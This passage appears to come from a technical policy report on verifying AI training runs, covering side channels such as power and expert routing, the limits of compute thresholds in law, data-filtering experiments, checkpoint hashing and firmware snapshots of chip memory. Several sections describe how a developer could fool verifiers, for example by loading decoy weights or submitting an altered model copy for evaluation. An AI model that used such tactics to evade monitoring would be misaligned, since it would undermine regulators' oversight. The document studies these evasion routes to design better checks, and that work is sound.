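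In principle, a verifier could reduce the noise by averaging power readings from thousands of chips over several weeks, but it would then need to know very accurately how much power training on the declared dataset should use. Gregersen and colleagues saw shifts of up to 10 watts when they moved the same test to another machine, which they attributed to differences between individual chips. For a reliable comparison, the verifier would probably have to run the declared data through the same model on the same chips, which would require the developer's files.

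A direct test of whether power reveals subject matter would be to train the same model twice on the same chips, with text on different subjects and everything else equal. None of these studies did this. Rahman and Tajdari did not try to distinguish between training datasets either.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the text affects which parts of the model process it. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses four for each token. The total arithmetic per token is the same whichever four it uses. But if the experts are on different chips, the work and traffic at each chip depend on the router's selections, and therefore on the text.

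The choice of experts can indicate the kind of text. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model that *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analysed, one expert handled 78% of the code tokens and 65% of the mathematics tokens. *Beyond Distillation* (2021) found that translation models tended to use similar experts for related languages. A verifier who knew what each expert specialised in could look for a large amount of code or a particular group of languages.

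More detailed records can reveal the text itself. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a second model to work out tokens from the experts that processed them, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. That is enough to tell what a passage is about, so the result is strong evidence that routing can reveal subject matter. However, the method requires a record of which experts each token used. A counter that reports how busy each chip was during the last second gives only totals for thousands of tokens, and their result does not show that anyone could recover the subject from those totals.

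An overloaded expert slows down the whole run, so training software usually encourages the router to spread tokens evenly, which also makes the totals uninformative. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which each expert has a fixed computing budget and selects tokens to fill it, so the load on each expert stays the same whatever the text contains. The declared 70-billion-parameter model is dense and has no such routing.

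### Storage traffic and reinforcement learning

The chips receive the training data from storage, and the size of the files can indicate what form the data takes. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes. Spread over 44.5 days, that is about 16 megabytes per second for the whole cluster, which is very little compared with the traffic between chips. A 200-kilobyte photograph that the model processes as 500 tokens takes up 400 bytes per token, 100 times as much as text.

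High storage traffic could therefore contradict a declaration that a model was trained only on text. A developer could avoid this by converting the images into tokens beforehand. If the files are compressed, storage traffic could also expose the shuffled dataset, because random sequences of tokens compress less well than ordinary sentences. General and hazardous text would probably compress by similar amounts, so the verifier still couldn't tell them apart.

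Reinforcement learning produces a more distinctive pattern. The model generates answers, software scores them, and the optimizer updates the weights. Tao and colleagues note that generating answers changes the workload. The chips spend much of this phase waiting for data from memory, whereas the update involves the heavy arithmetic of ordinary training. A verifier could look for this alternation in power or memory readings and estimate how much of the run used reinforcement learning.

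The operation counts also depend on the content here, because the model can stop after a short answer or continue for thousands of tokens. Long answers might indicate difficult problems, and activity on the servers' ordinary processors between phases might indicate that the software was running code to check answers. However, the pattern could be the same whether the developer was rewarding the model for repairing security flaws or for exploiting them.

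## Why a compute figure does not settle a model's capabilities or purpose

A count of operations doesn't show what the training text was about, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States had good reasons to write such counts into their rules. For a given training method, more compute usually produces a more capable model, and a developer can work out the total before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers make this estimate anyway, because they have to plan for large runs that cost millions of dollars. An outsider can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

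### From compute to loss, and from loss to test scores

The link between compute and capability starts with the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that the loss falls in a regular way as the model and the dataset grow. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used form of this "scaling law":

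$L = E + \dfrac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \dfrac{B}{D^{\beta}}$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other four values are constants researchers fit to their results. A developer with more compute can reach a lower loss by dividing it sensibly between more parameters and more tokens.

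The formula has no term for the subject of the text. Researchers fit its constants to one kind of data and one way of training, and a different dataset can give different constants. The loss is an average over all the test text. Suppose 0.1% of that text is about pathogens, and a change in the training data raises the loss on those passages by 0.5. The average rises by only 0.0005, so the change could remove most of the model's knowledge of pathogens while barely affecting its overall loss.

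Loss is also not the same as ability. To predict a benchmark score, forecasters often put the loss into a second formula, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write as

$\text{accuracy} = \dfrac{a}{1 + e^{-b(L_0 - L)}} + d$

This is an S-shaped curve. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%, so $d$ is 0.25 and $a$ is at most 0.75. If $L_0$ is 2.0 and $b$ is 20 (illustrative values), reducing the loss from 2.4 to 2.2 raises accuracy from 25% to 26%, and reducing it again to 2.0 raises accuracy to about 63%. The constants have to be fitted separately for each task, so a verifier who knew the loss exactly would still need test results to predict what the model could do. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that larger models score worse than smaller ones on some benchmarks.

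Heim and Koessler add one more step, from capability to risk. How dangerous a capable model is depends partly on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

### The same compute with different data

Researchers can test how much the data matters by holding compute fixed and changing only the text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and worked questions.

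O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on the full dataset. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach hazardous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, mostly technical vocabulary from virology and related fields. It removed about 8% of the documents in the first stage and 9% in the second. To bring the total back to 550 billion tokens, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

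The models had the same architecture, batch size and sequence length. Each run took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly five days on 128 H100s, so a verifier who counted operations and bytes could not have told the runs apart. The finished models were different:

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
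| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would give about 25% on either biology test, so the filtered model had no measurable knowledge on the second. The gap on the first test is too large to come from the choice of questions, because with 868 questions the standard error of each score is less than two percentage points. Three more models with other combinations of filters scored between 34% and 37% on the first test, so a single unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

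The biology questions test knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make them, and the models were small and far from the state of the art. The experiment is strong evidence that models trained with equal compute can differ in their knowledge of a hazardous subject, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be between models with 70 billion parameters.

A verifier would probably not notice the filtering either. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took no more than 0.83% of the training compute, and a developer could do it beforehand on other machines.

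Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering training data in terms of compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical articles and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

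When one study removed whole medical documents from the training data, its largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the compute. When the study instead replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

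The placeholder method is a particular problem for a verifier because it keeps each sequence the same length, so the operation counts don't change. If the factor of 7,000 applied to the declared run of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the model would be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. This is only an illustration, because the largest model in the experiment was almost forty times smaller than the declared one. But the effect became stronger as Rathi and Radford trained larger models, so there is no sign that it disappears with scale.

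### More capability from the same compute

Data is one reason two runs with the same FLOP can produce different models. Another is that researchers keep finding better architectures and training methods. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six every year.

The difference between the slow and fast ends of that range compounds each year. If a model needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today, an equally good model three years from now would need $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at the slow rate and $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ at the fast one, a 27-fold difference. To convert a FLOP count into a level of capability, a verifier would have to know how good the developer's methods were, and companies often keep their best methods secret.

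A developer can also benefit from compute that it or someone else used earlier. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces text or predictions, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about 90%. One set of experiments shows a 60% reduction, but the 90% figure is based partly on students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student doesn't necessarily match its teacher at everything. Still, if the 15 trillion tokens in the running case came partly from a stronger model, the declared model could be more capable than its FLOP count suggests.

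The developer might copy a small trained model into part of a larger one and continue training from there, instead of starting from random weights. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20 to 76% from this technique. If the small model was trained elsewhere, the meters on the 4,096 chips would not record that training.

After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For the declared model, 1% is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or less than eleven hours on the 4,096 chips. (The estimate comes from a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues. It predates the reasoning models that developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning, so it may be too low for recent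 systems.)

This small amount of compute can change the model a lot. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, the declared model would perform like one trained with $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos think that fine-tuning mostly makes a model better at particular tasks and rarely adds general ability. Both claims can be true, but getting better at a particular task may be enough to matter under a rule about one dangerous skill.

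Finally, a developer can spend more compute each time the model answers a question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce a hundred answers and let a second program choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They think that going beyond this continues to help in mathematics and coding. The main drawback is that the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer. None of this happens during the 44.5 days of training, so even a perfect record of the run would not include it.

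All these conversion factors are rough, and multiplying them together would be wrong because the techniques overlap. But they show that what a given amount of compute can achieve is much more uncertain than the verifier's count of that compute. An estimate from chip utilisation might be wrong by a quarter, whereas any one of these techniques might be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

### Compute thresholds in law

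Laws with compute thresholds show how much a regulator can do with a compute figure alone. The table compares three rules with the declared run of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | The declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Adopted in 2024; the European Commission can change the figure | 63% of the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Signed in September 2025 | 6.3% of the threshold |
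| US Executive Order 14110, general models | 10²⁶ operations | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 6.3% of the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ operations | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 63 times the threshold, if the rule applied |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute line belongs to a category meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model that is below the line because of its data, its number of users or other criteria, so the declared model could still be included even though it isn't presumed to belong.

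The most advanced models keep getting more capable, while the legal compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the EU threshold to cover no more than a few existing models. By the end of that December, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about twenty. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models that stay below the threshold.

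A regulator also has to decide which compute to count. The AI Act's introductory text counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run and developers fine-tune the same model many times. Pistillo and Villalobos would add fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that this is roughly the smallest increase that produces a statistically clear improvement in the loss.

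They also suggest dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would lower the EU figure to $10^{24}$ FLOP. The declared run would then exceed its threshold only if its training text came from a teacher model. To apply the correction, the regulator would need to know where the text came from, which a FLOP count cannot show.

The rule on biological models in the revoked US order raised the same difficulty. It applied to models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the letters that represent DNA or proteins. The 4,096 chips would pass that figure after about 17 hours. A verifier with perfect meters would then know that the run was large enough for the rule, but would need to see the data to judge whether the rule covered it. Even then, people could disagree about whether a mixed dataset was "primarily" biological.

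Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology. Specialised biological models need about a hundred times less compute than general ones, so many more developers could cross any useful threshold. Researchers also know less about how these models improve with scale, and data quality seems to matter more.

When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on the system's actual risks. The state later passed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold. This suggests that lawmakers had no other measure as easy to apply.

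### Purpose

Better scaling laws would help a regulator predict a model's capabilities from compute, but not its purpose. Capabilities are a property of the finished weights, so someone who has the weights can test them, whereas purpose depends on people's plans, which can change after the training run ends.

One set of weights can serve many purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, at the end of 2024. The people who made them could choose their own uses long after Meta's training runs had finished, so no record of those runs could have listed the uses in advance.

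People can also give a model information it never learned in training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the filtered models answered many of the biology questions correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A user who connects such a model to a search tool can therefore restore part of what the developer removed, without further training.

A dataset's contents offer some evidence of purpose. A developer that trains mainly on protein sequences is probably interested in biology. But a company designing vaccines and a group designing a weapon might both want a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus, and could use much of the same data. The verifier would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as contracts, customers, staff and internal plans.

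Regulators could ask developers to declare a model's purpose. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers in which developers would report each advanced model before releasing it. An entry would include the training compute, the type and origin of the data, and a description of the model's functions. The developer would confirm or update it twice a year. A verifier could check the part about data against the training files. The description of functions is harder to check because it is partly a promise, but a regulator could still compare it with what the developer later did and penalise a false statement.

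Regulating how a model is used is the better approach for many harms. Heim and Koessler give the example of discrimination by AI systems in hiring and education. The harm depends on how an employer or school applies the model, and a small model can cause it as easily as a large one. The AI Act covers these uses with separate rules that don't refer to training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

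People who defend compute thresholds accept most of these objections. Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for the regulator to evaluate. The results would determine which safety measures the developer had to take. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users identifies the platforms that regulators most need to examine, but it doesn't measure how harmful a platform is.

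*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why regulators start with compute even though better measures exist. Ideally, regulators would limit the risk itself, such as the probability that a model helps somebody carry out an attack, but estimates of such probabilities are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk and indicate it better than compute does, but a developer can't test a model before training it. Compute is the least accurate of the three measures, but it is the only one that is easy to obtain before training starts.

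This defence is convincing for rules about general capability. The data-filtering experiment supports it, because changing the data had a large effect on hazardous biology and little effect on the general benchmarks. A company also can't easily train a leading general model with a small fraction of its competitors' compute when they all use similar methods. If the compute filter selects a harmless model, evaluating the model can correct the mistake at a moderate cost.

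The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, because they may never be evaluated. A distilled model, or one trained on unusually dangerous data, could fall below the threshold and still have the capability that worries the regulator. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover many more developers, most of them harmless. Heim and Koessler recognise this trade-off and recommend updating thresholds regularly. Regular updates can keep pace with the average improvement in algorithms, but they can't identify a small run that uses dangerous data. A regulator concerned about a specific danger therefore should not treat a low compute figure as evidence of safety.

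The filter's usefulness also depends on the regulator evaluating the model that the selected run produced, and the developer may have a reason to submit a different one. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer processes a hazardous subject properly. It lowered scores on hazardous biology about as much as filtering the training data did, but the effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A developer could apply circuit breaking to a copy of its model, submit the copy for evaluation and keep the original. The declared compute would still be accurate, even though the regulator had tested different weights from the ones the developer kept.

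## Hashing checkpoints and matching them to chip memory

During the 44.5-day run, the 4,096 chips produce about 3.84 million versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, one for each training step. A regulator who evaluates a model needs to know whether it is the last of these versions or a different model the developer prepared for the evaluation. The developer can help show which it is by hashing its checkpoint files during the run. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could also help by hashing the weights in the chip's memory at moments the developer can't predict.

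### What the developer hashes

Anyone who wanted to repeat a training run would need much more than the final weights. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, lists what the developer should hash so that someone else could do it:

- the model's architecture, including the order in which the files store the weights
- the training procedure, including the loss function, the optimizer, settings such as the learning rate, and the random seeds (the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices)
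- a numbered list of all the training items, with a hash of each
- for each checkpoint, the number of steps so far, the weights, the optimizer's running averages, and the numbers of the training items that the run used before the next checkpoint

For a large run, the developer should also hash the code, the versions of its software libraries, and a description of how it divided the model among the chips, because all can affect how the chips round their results.

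Berghoff, who works for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, suggests a separate hash tree for each kind of information. The developer hashes the tops of these trees together to get a single root. The tree for the checkpoints is binary, like the Merkle tree with files A to D, because the verifier will ask to see only a few checkpoints. The verifier needs all the weights within a checkpoint, so each hash there can cover many pieces.

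The hashes take up little space if the pieces are large. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the 15 trillion tokens form 1.8 billion sequences. With a 32-byte hash for each sequence, the hashes take 59 gigabytes in total, about a thousandth of the space the tokens take.

### How large the checkpoints are

At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume is about seven times as large. The chips do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit weights, but the optimizer usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages. Together these take up 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 980 gigabytes for the declared model. *TierCheck* (2026) gives the same figure per weight. MLCommons, a consortium that runs computing benchmarks, uses 912 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model in its storage test. The checkpoint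 doesn't need the gradients, because the next training step calculates new ones.

A hash of the 140-gigabyte file is enough to identify the model. But a verifier who wants to continue training from that point also needs the optimizer's data. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), leaving it out can make the updates erratic when training resumes.

Developers save checkpoints often because hardware fails often. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) cites the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, where something failed every 2.8 hours on about 16,000 chips. The table shows how much storage the declared run would need if the developer kept every checkpoint.

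| Checkpoints kept | 16-bit weights only | With optimizer data |
|---|---|---|
| One | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| One a day (44) | 6.2 TB | 43 TB |
| One an hour (1,068) | 150 TB | 1,050 TB |

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, lets developers keep deleting most of their old checkpoints, as they normally do. The scientist hashes all the checkpoints from one epoch (one pass through the training data) into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which stretches of training the verifier will check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the rest.

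Large language models often see most of their data only once, so the developer in the running case would have to do this every day or so instead. It would need about 24 terabytes for one day's hourly checkpoints, plus room for the ones it had to keep. The drawback is that if an employee reported six months later that something had happened on day 20, most of that day's checkpoints would be gone, and the verifier couldn't go back and check them.

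Hashing a checkpoint once an hour takes little time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports hashing the weights and optimizer data of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 processor. At that speed, the eight servers that hold one copy of the declared model would take about 19 seconds to hash their parts of a checkpoint, and they could do it while training continued. Hashing after every one-second training step would be impractical.

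Developers can also hash the intermediate results inside the model, so that a verifier could later check a small part of the calculation without repeating whole steps. Hashing the results for every layer at every step would take about 307 million hashes in a run with 80 layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes grouping layers and steps into blocks and hashing only the results at the edges of each block. If each block covers 10 layers and 1,000 steps, this takes about 31,000 hashes, and the verifier can recalculate the results inside a block.

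### What the commitment proves

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so the developer has to hand over each root promptly. It can send the root to the verifier, who records when it arrives, or publish it in a log that nobody can edit. It should also sign the root so that it can't later deny having sent it. The verifier should accept only one root for each checkpoint, because a developer that could commit to several versions might wait to see what the inspection covered and then reveal the most convenient one.

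A commitment fixes a file's contents and date, but it doesn't show that training produced the file. A developer could fill a 140-gigabyte file with random numbers and hash it.

As with the training data, nothing connects the committed checkpoints to the 4,096 chips, which could have been training a different model. A complete set of hashed checkpoints makes this kind of cheating harder, because the developer would need a convincing sequence in which each checkpoint leads to the next. The verifier can test the sequence by re-running parts of the training, but even a perfect result would not show which chips did the original work.

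### Why related files fail to match

Two models can be almost identical and still have unrelated hashes. In practice, three common operations break a match.

Rounding is the simplest change that alters a checkpoint's hash. If a weight is 0.1, the nearest number in the 32-bit format is about 0.1000000015, while in the 16-bit format common in training it is about 0.1000977. The difference hardly affects the model's answers, but the two files have different hashes. A verifier with the 32-bit checkpoint can round it in the same way and hash the result. It can't recover the 32-bit checkpoint from the 16-bit file, because rounding discards digits. Developers often round further, to 8 or 4 bits, before they release a model, so they should record the exact rounding method.

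Re-sharding means dividing the same weights among chips or files in a different way. A developer might save a model from 64 chips during training and later re-shard it to run on eight. Suppose a matrix has 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. If each chip saves a row, the files contain (1, 2) and (3, 4). If each chip saves a column, they contain (1, 3) and (2, 4), so both files' hashes change even though the weights are the same. To avoid this, the parties can agree on a standard order and hash each whole matrix under its name, however many chips it was spread across.

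Fine-tuning changes the weights, and even one step usually alters nearly all of them. The failed match is correct in this case because the model is different. The developer has to show that the fine-tuned model started from the committed checkpoint and provide a record of the further training. Comparing the two sets of weights may suggest that one came from the other, but it does not show what the model learned in between.

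### Model signing

Companies have begun to sign the models they release. In April 2025, OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing and checking models of any size. A common format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists all the model's files with a hash of each, signs the list, and distributes the signature as a separate file. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

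NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models and tells users to make sure, before checking a signature, that they haven't added, removed or changed any files.

These signatures protect users against models altered after release. They contain no evidence about training, because the publisher adds them after training. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, and its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working on adding information about training data and hardware. Without a separate check, that information would only be the publisher's own signed statement.

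Still, a verifier could use the format. If the regulator evaluated a signed model, anyone could check that the public was using the same files. The developer could also sign checkpoints during the run, which would commit it to their contents much earlier, but the signatures would not link those checkpoints to the chips.

### Snapshots of chip memory

Shavit proposes getting this connection from the chips' memory. Firmware could occasionally take a snapshot of the part of the model that a chip holds, called a shard:

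1. At every clock cycle, there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of the weights in its memory to the server's main processor, which saves them in the developer's own storage.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the same weights.
4. It stores the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

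The interruptions have to be random. If the developer knew when the next one was due, it could load harmless weights into memory just beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards.

Later, the verifier reads the hash and asks for the weights behind it. The developer must produce the saved shard with the same hash and a training transcript that explains how training led to it. The transcript contains the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. If the developer can't provide both, the verifier treats this as a sign of a violation.

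In the running case, each shard has about 1.09 billion weights and takes up 2.2 gigabytes. Shavit suggests about one snapshot per chip every ten days, which would give 410 a day across the cluster and about 18,000 over the whole run. The developer would need 40 terabytes to store them. All the chips may have to wait while one is frozen. If they do, and each snapshot takes a second, the run would lose about five hours, or 0.5% of its time.

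A snapshot will rarely be taken at the same step as a checkpoint. To compare them, the verifier can resume training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot and stop at the snapshot's step. The result will be close to the saved shard but probably not identical. Arun and colleagues point out that computers can get different answers for $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ because they round after each addition, and different chips may add in different orders. The developer therefore has to keep the exact shard rather than recreate it later.

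A genuine match is strong evidence because a different run would almost certainly not produce the same shard. Shavit notes that even if each weight could take only two values, a shard with a million weights would have $2^{1,000,000}$ possible states. However, a developer that already knows the shard might try to invent a false history for it, most simply by claiming that it contained the random starting weights and that no training had happened yet. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known method, so that the verifier could generate them again.

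The developer can also commit to its settings and ordered data before the first step, with the chips' firmware logging a hash of them. Nobody knows at that point what the later snapshots will contain, so the developer can't choose data to fit them. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training.

### How many chips to inspect

A verifier may not trust hashes sent over the internet from hardware the developer holds. Shavit therefore proposes physically inspecting randomly chosen chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes, and looks for signs of tampering.

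One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run, so the verifier needs to inspect only a sample. Shavit gives the number as

$s \ge \dfrac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1 - \dfrac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)} \cdot \dfrac{T_m}{T}$

where

- $s$ is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- $p$ is the probability of detection that the verifier wants
- $H$ is the threshold for a large run, in FLOP
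- $a$ is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- $C$ is the number of chips the developer owns
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period, in days
- $T$ is the time that the developer takes to perform $H$ FLOP, in days

Performing $H$ operations in $T$ days takes at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so $H/(aTC)$ is the share of the developer's chips that must have taken part. The probability that such a chip took at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one random inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this chance into the number of inspections needed to find evidence with probability $p$.

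Take a threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s. The monitoring period and the run both last 30 days, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, one chip performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day. The run needs at least 2,431 chips, or 2.43% of the total, and 95% of those will have taken a snapshot. Each inspection therefore has a 2.31% chance of finding one, and

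$s \ge \dfrac{\log(0.1)}{\log(1 - 0.0231)} \approx 98.5$

so the verifier has to inspect 99 chips a month.

This guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, or $1.26 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A snapshot from the first $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Only the second half of the run leaves snapshots that do, and the formula gives the number of chips the verifier must inspect for that half. To get the same guarantee for a run the size of the declared one, the verifier would have to set $H$ at $3.15 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and inspect 199 chips a month.

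The table shows what happens when one value changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the example | Chips to inspect every 30 days |
|---|---|
| No change | 99 |
| 99% chance of detection | 198 |
| Half the threshold | 199 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 199 |
| One snapshot per chip per day | 94 |
| One snapshot per chip every 100 days | 365 |
| 10 million chips | 9,969 |

The snapshot rate of 0.1 a day is a sensible compromise. Taking ten times as many snapshots would save only five inspections a month, while taking a tenth as many would require almost four times as many inspections.

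The formula assumes that every chip in the run works at its peak rate, which minimizes the number of chips the developer needs. A real run would need more chips and so be easier to catch. If a hidden run used 4,096 of the 100,000 chips for a full month after passing the threshold, 99 inspections would have a 98% chance of finding a snapshot.

The developer also gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If the training run took 300 days instead of 30, it would need only a tenth as many chips, but the verifier would hold ten rounds of inspections instead of one. The chance of detection would fall from 90.1% to 89.9%. In every case Shavit calculated, the reduction was less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

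The number of inspections grows with the number of chips. Shavit considered a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. He estimated that the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

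All these figures depend on a complete list of chips to sample from. They also assume that a snapshot from a forbidden run will expose that run. This requires a reliable way to test the developer's transcript, and Shavit acknowledges that no such test existed in 2023.

### Finding the weights in memory

Different training software stores the weights in different parts of a chip's memory, and the number of weights on each chip can vary a lot. *TierCheck* describes a common method called ZeRO, which at its highest setting also divides the weights among chips that would otherwise hold identical copies. In the running case, each chip could then permanently hold as few as 17 million weights instead of 1.09 billion. Firmware can't distinguish weights from gradients or temporary results by their values alone.

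If the developer tells the firmware where to look, the developer could point it to a decoy. A 2.2-gigabyte shard of a harmless model would fit easily into the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, while the real weights were stored elsewhere. But the decoy would need its own convincing transcript. If the developer had used little compute to train it, that transcript would account for only a small part of the arithmetic the chips had performed.

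Shavit suggests two solutions. The firmware could save the program running on the chip along with the weights, so that the verifier could later work out how the program used memory. Alternatively, a server the verifier trusts could check and sign each program before the chip was allowed to run it. This would make a decoy harder to hide, but it would interfere much more with the developer's work, since engineers change their code often. Baker and colleagues point out another clue, which is that the chips regularly combine data related to the weights during training, and the weights are the main thing that leaves the cluster at the end. But they warn that monitoring software can't just treat whatever leaves the cluster as the trained model.

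Copying the whole memory would avoid the search, but it would require storing up to 80 gigabytes per snapshot, or about 1,500 terabytes over the run, and the developer would have to explain all of that data.

### Exempting other work

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs that have no weights to record. Because firmware could not reliably recognise these programs, Shavit would let developers exempt some of their chips from monitoring. The verifier could then say only that no forbidden training had happened on the monitored chips, and might press the developer to include more chips over time.

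Even with the newer workload classifiers, a developer wanting an exemption would have a reason to disguise its training. An alternative is to take snapshots of everything, including the program, and sort them later. Inference is easier to handle because the verifier can treat the weights in memory like any other snapshot and ask where they came from.

Small training runs add to the record-keeping, because a shard from a student's experiment may look like a shard of a very large model. The developer would therefore have to keep transcripts for every run that an inspection might cover. Shavit suggests exempting chips for education and small-scale research if their network connections are too limited for large-scale training.

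### Trusting the firmware

The developer might replace the firmware with a version that takes no snapshots of the weights. Chips can refuse firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer can agree to sign only versions that record the weights. But the manufacturer may already have signed older versions that don't, so the chip also has to reject those. The developer might also wait until just before an inspection to install the correct version. To rule this out, the chip would have to report earlier, in a signed statement, which firmware it was running.

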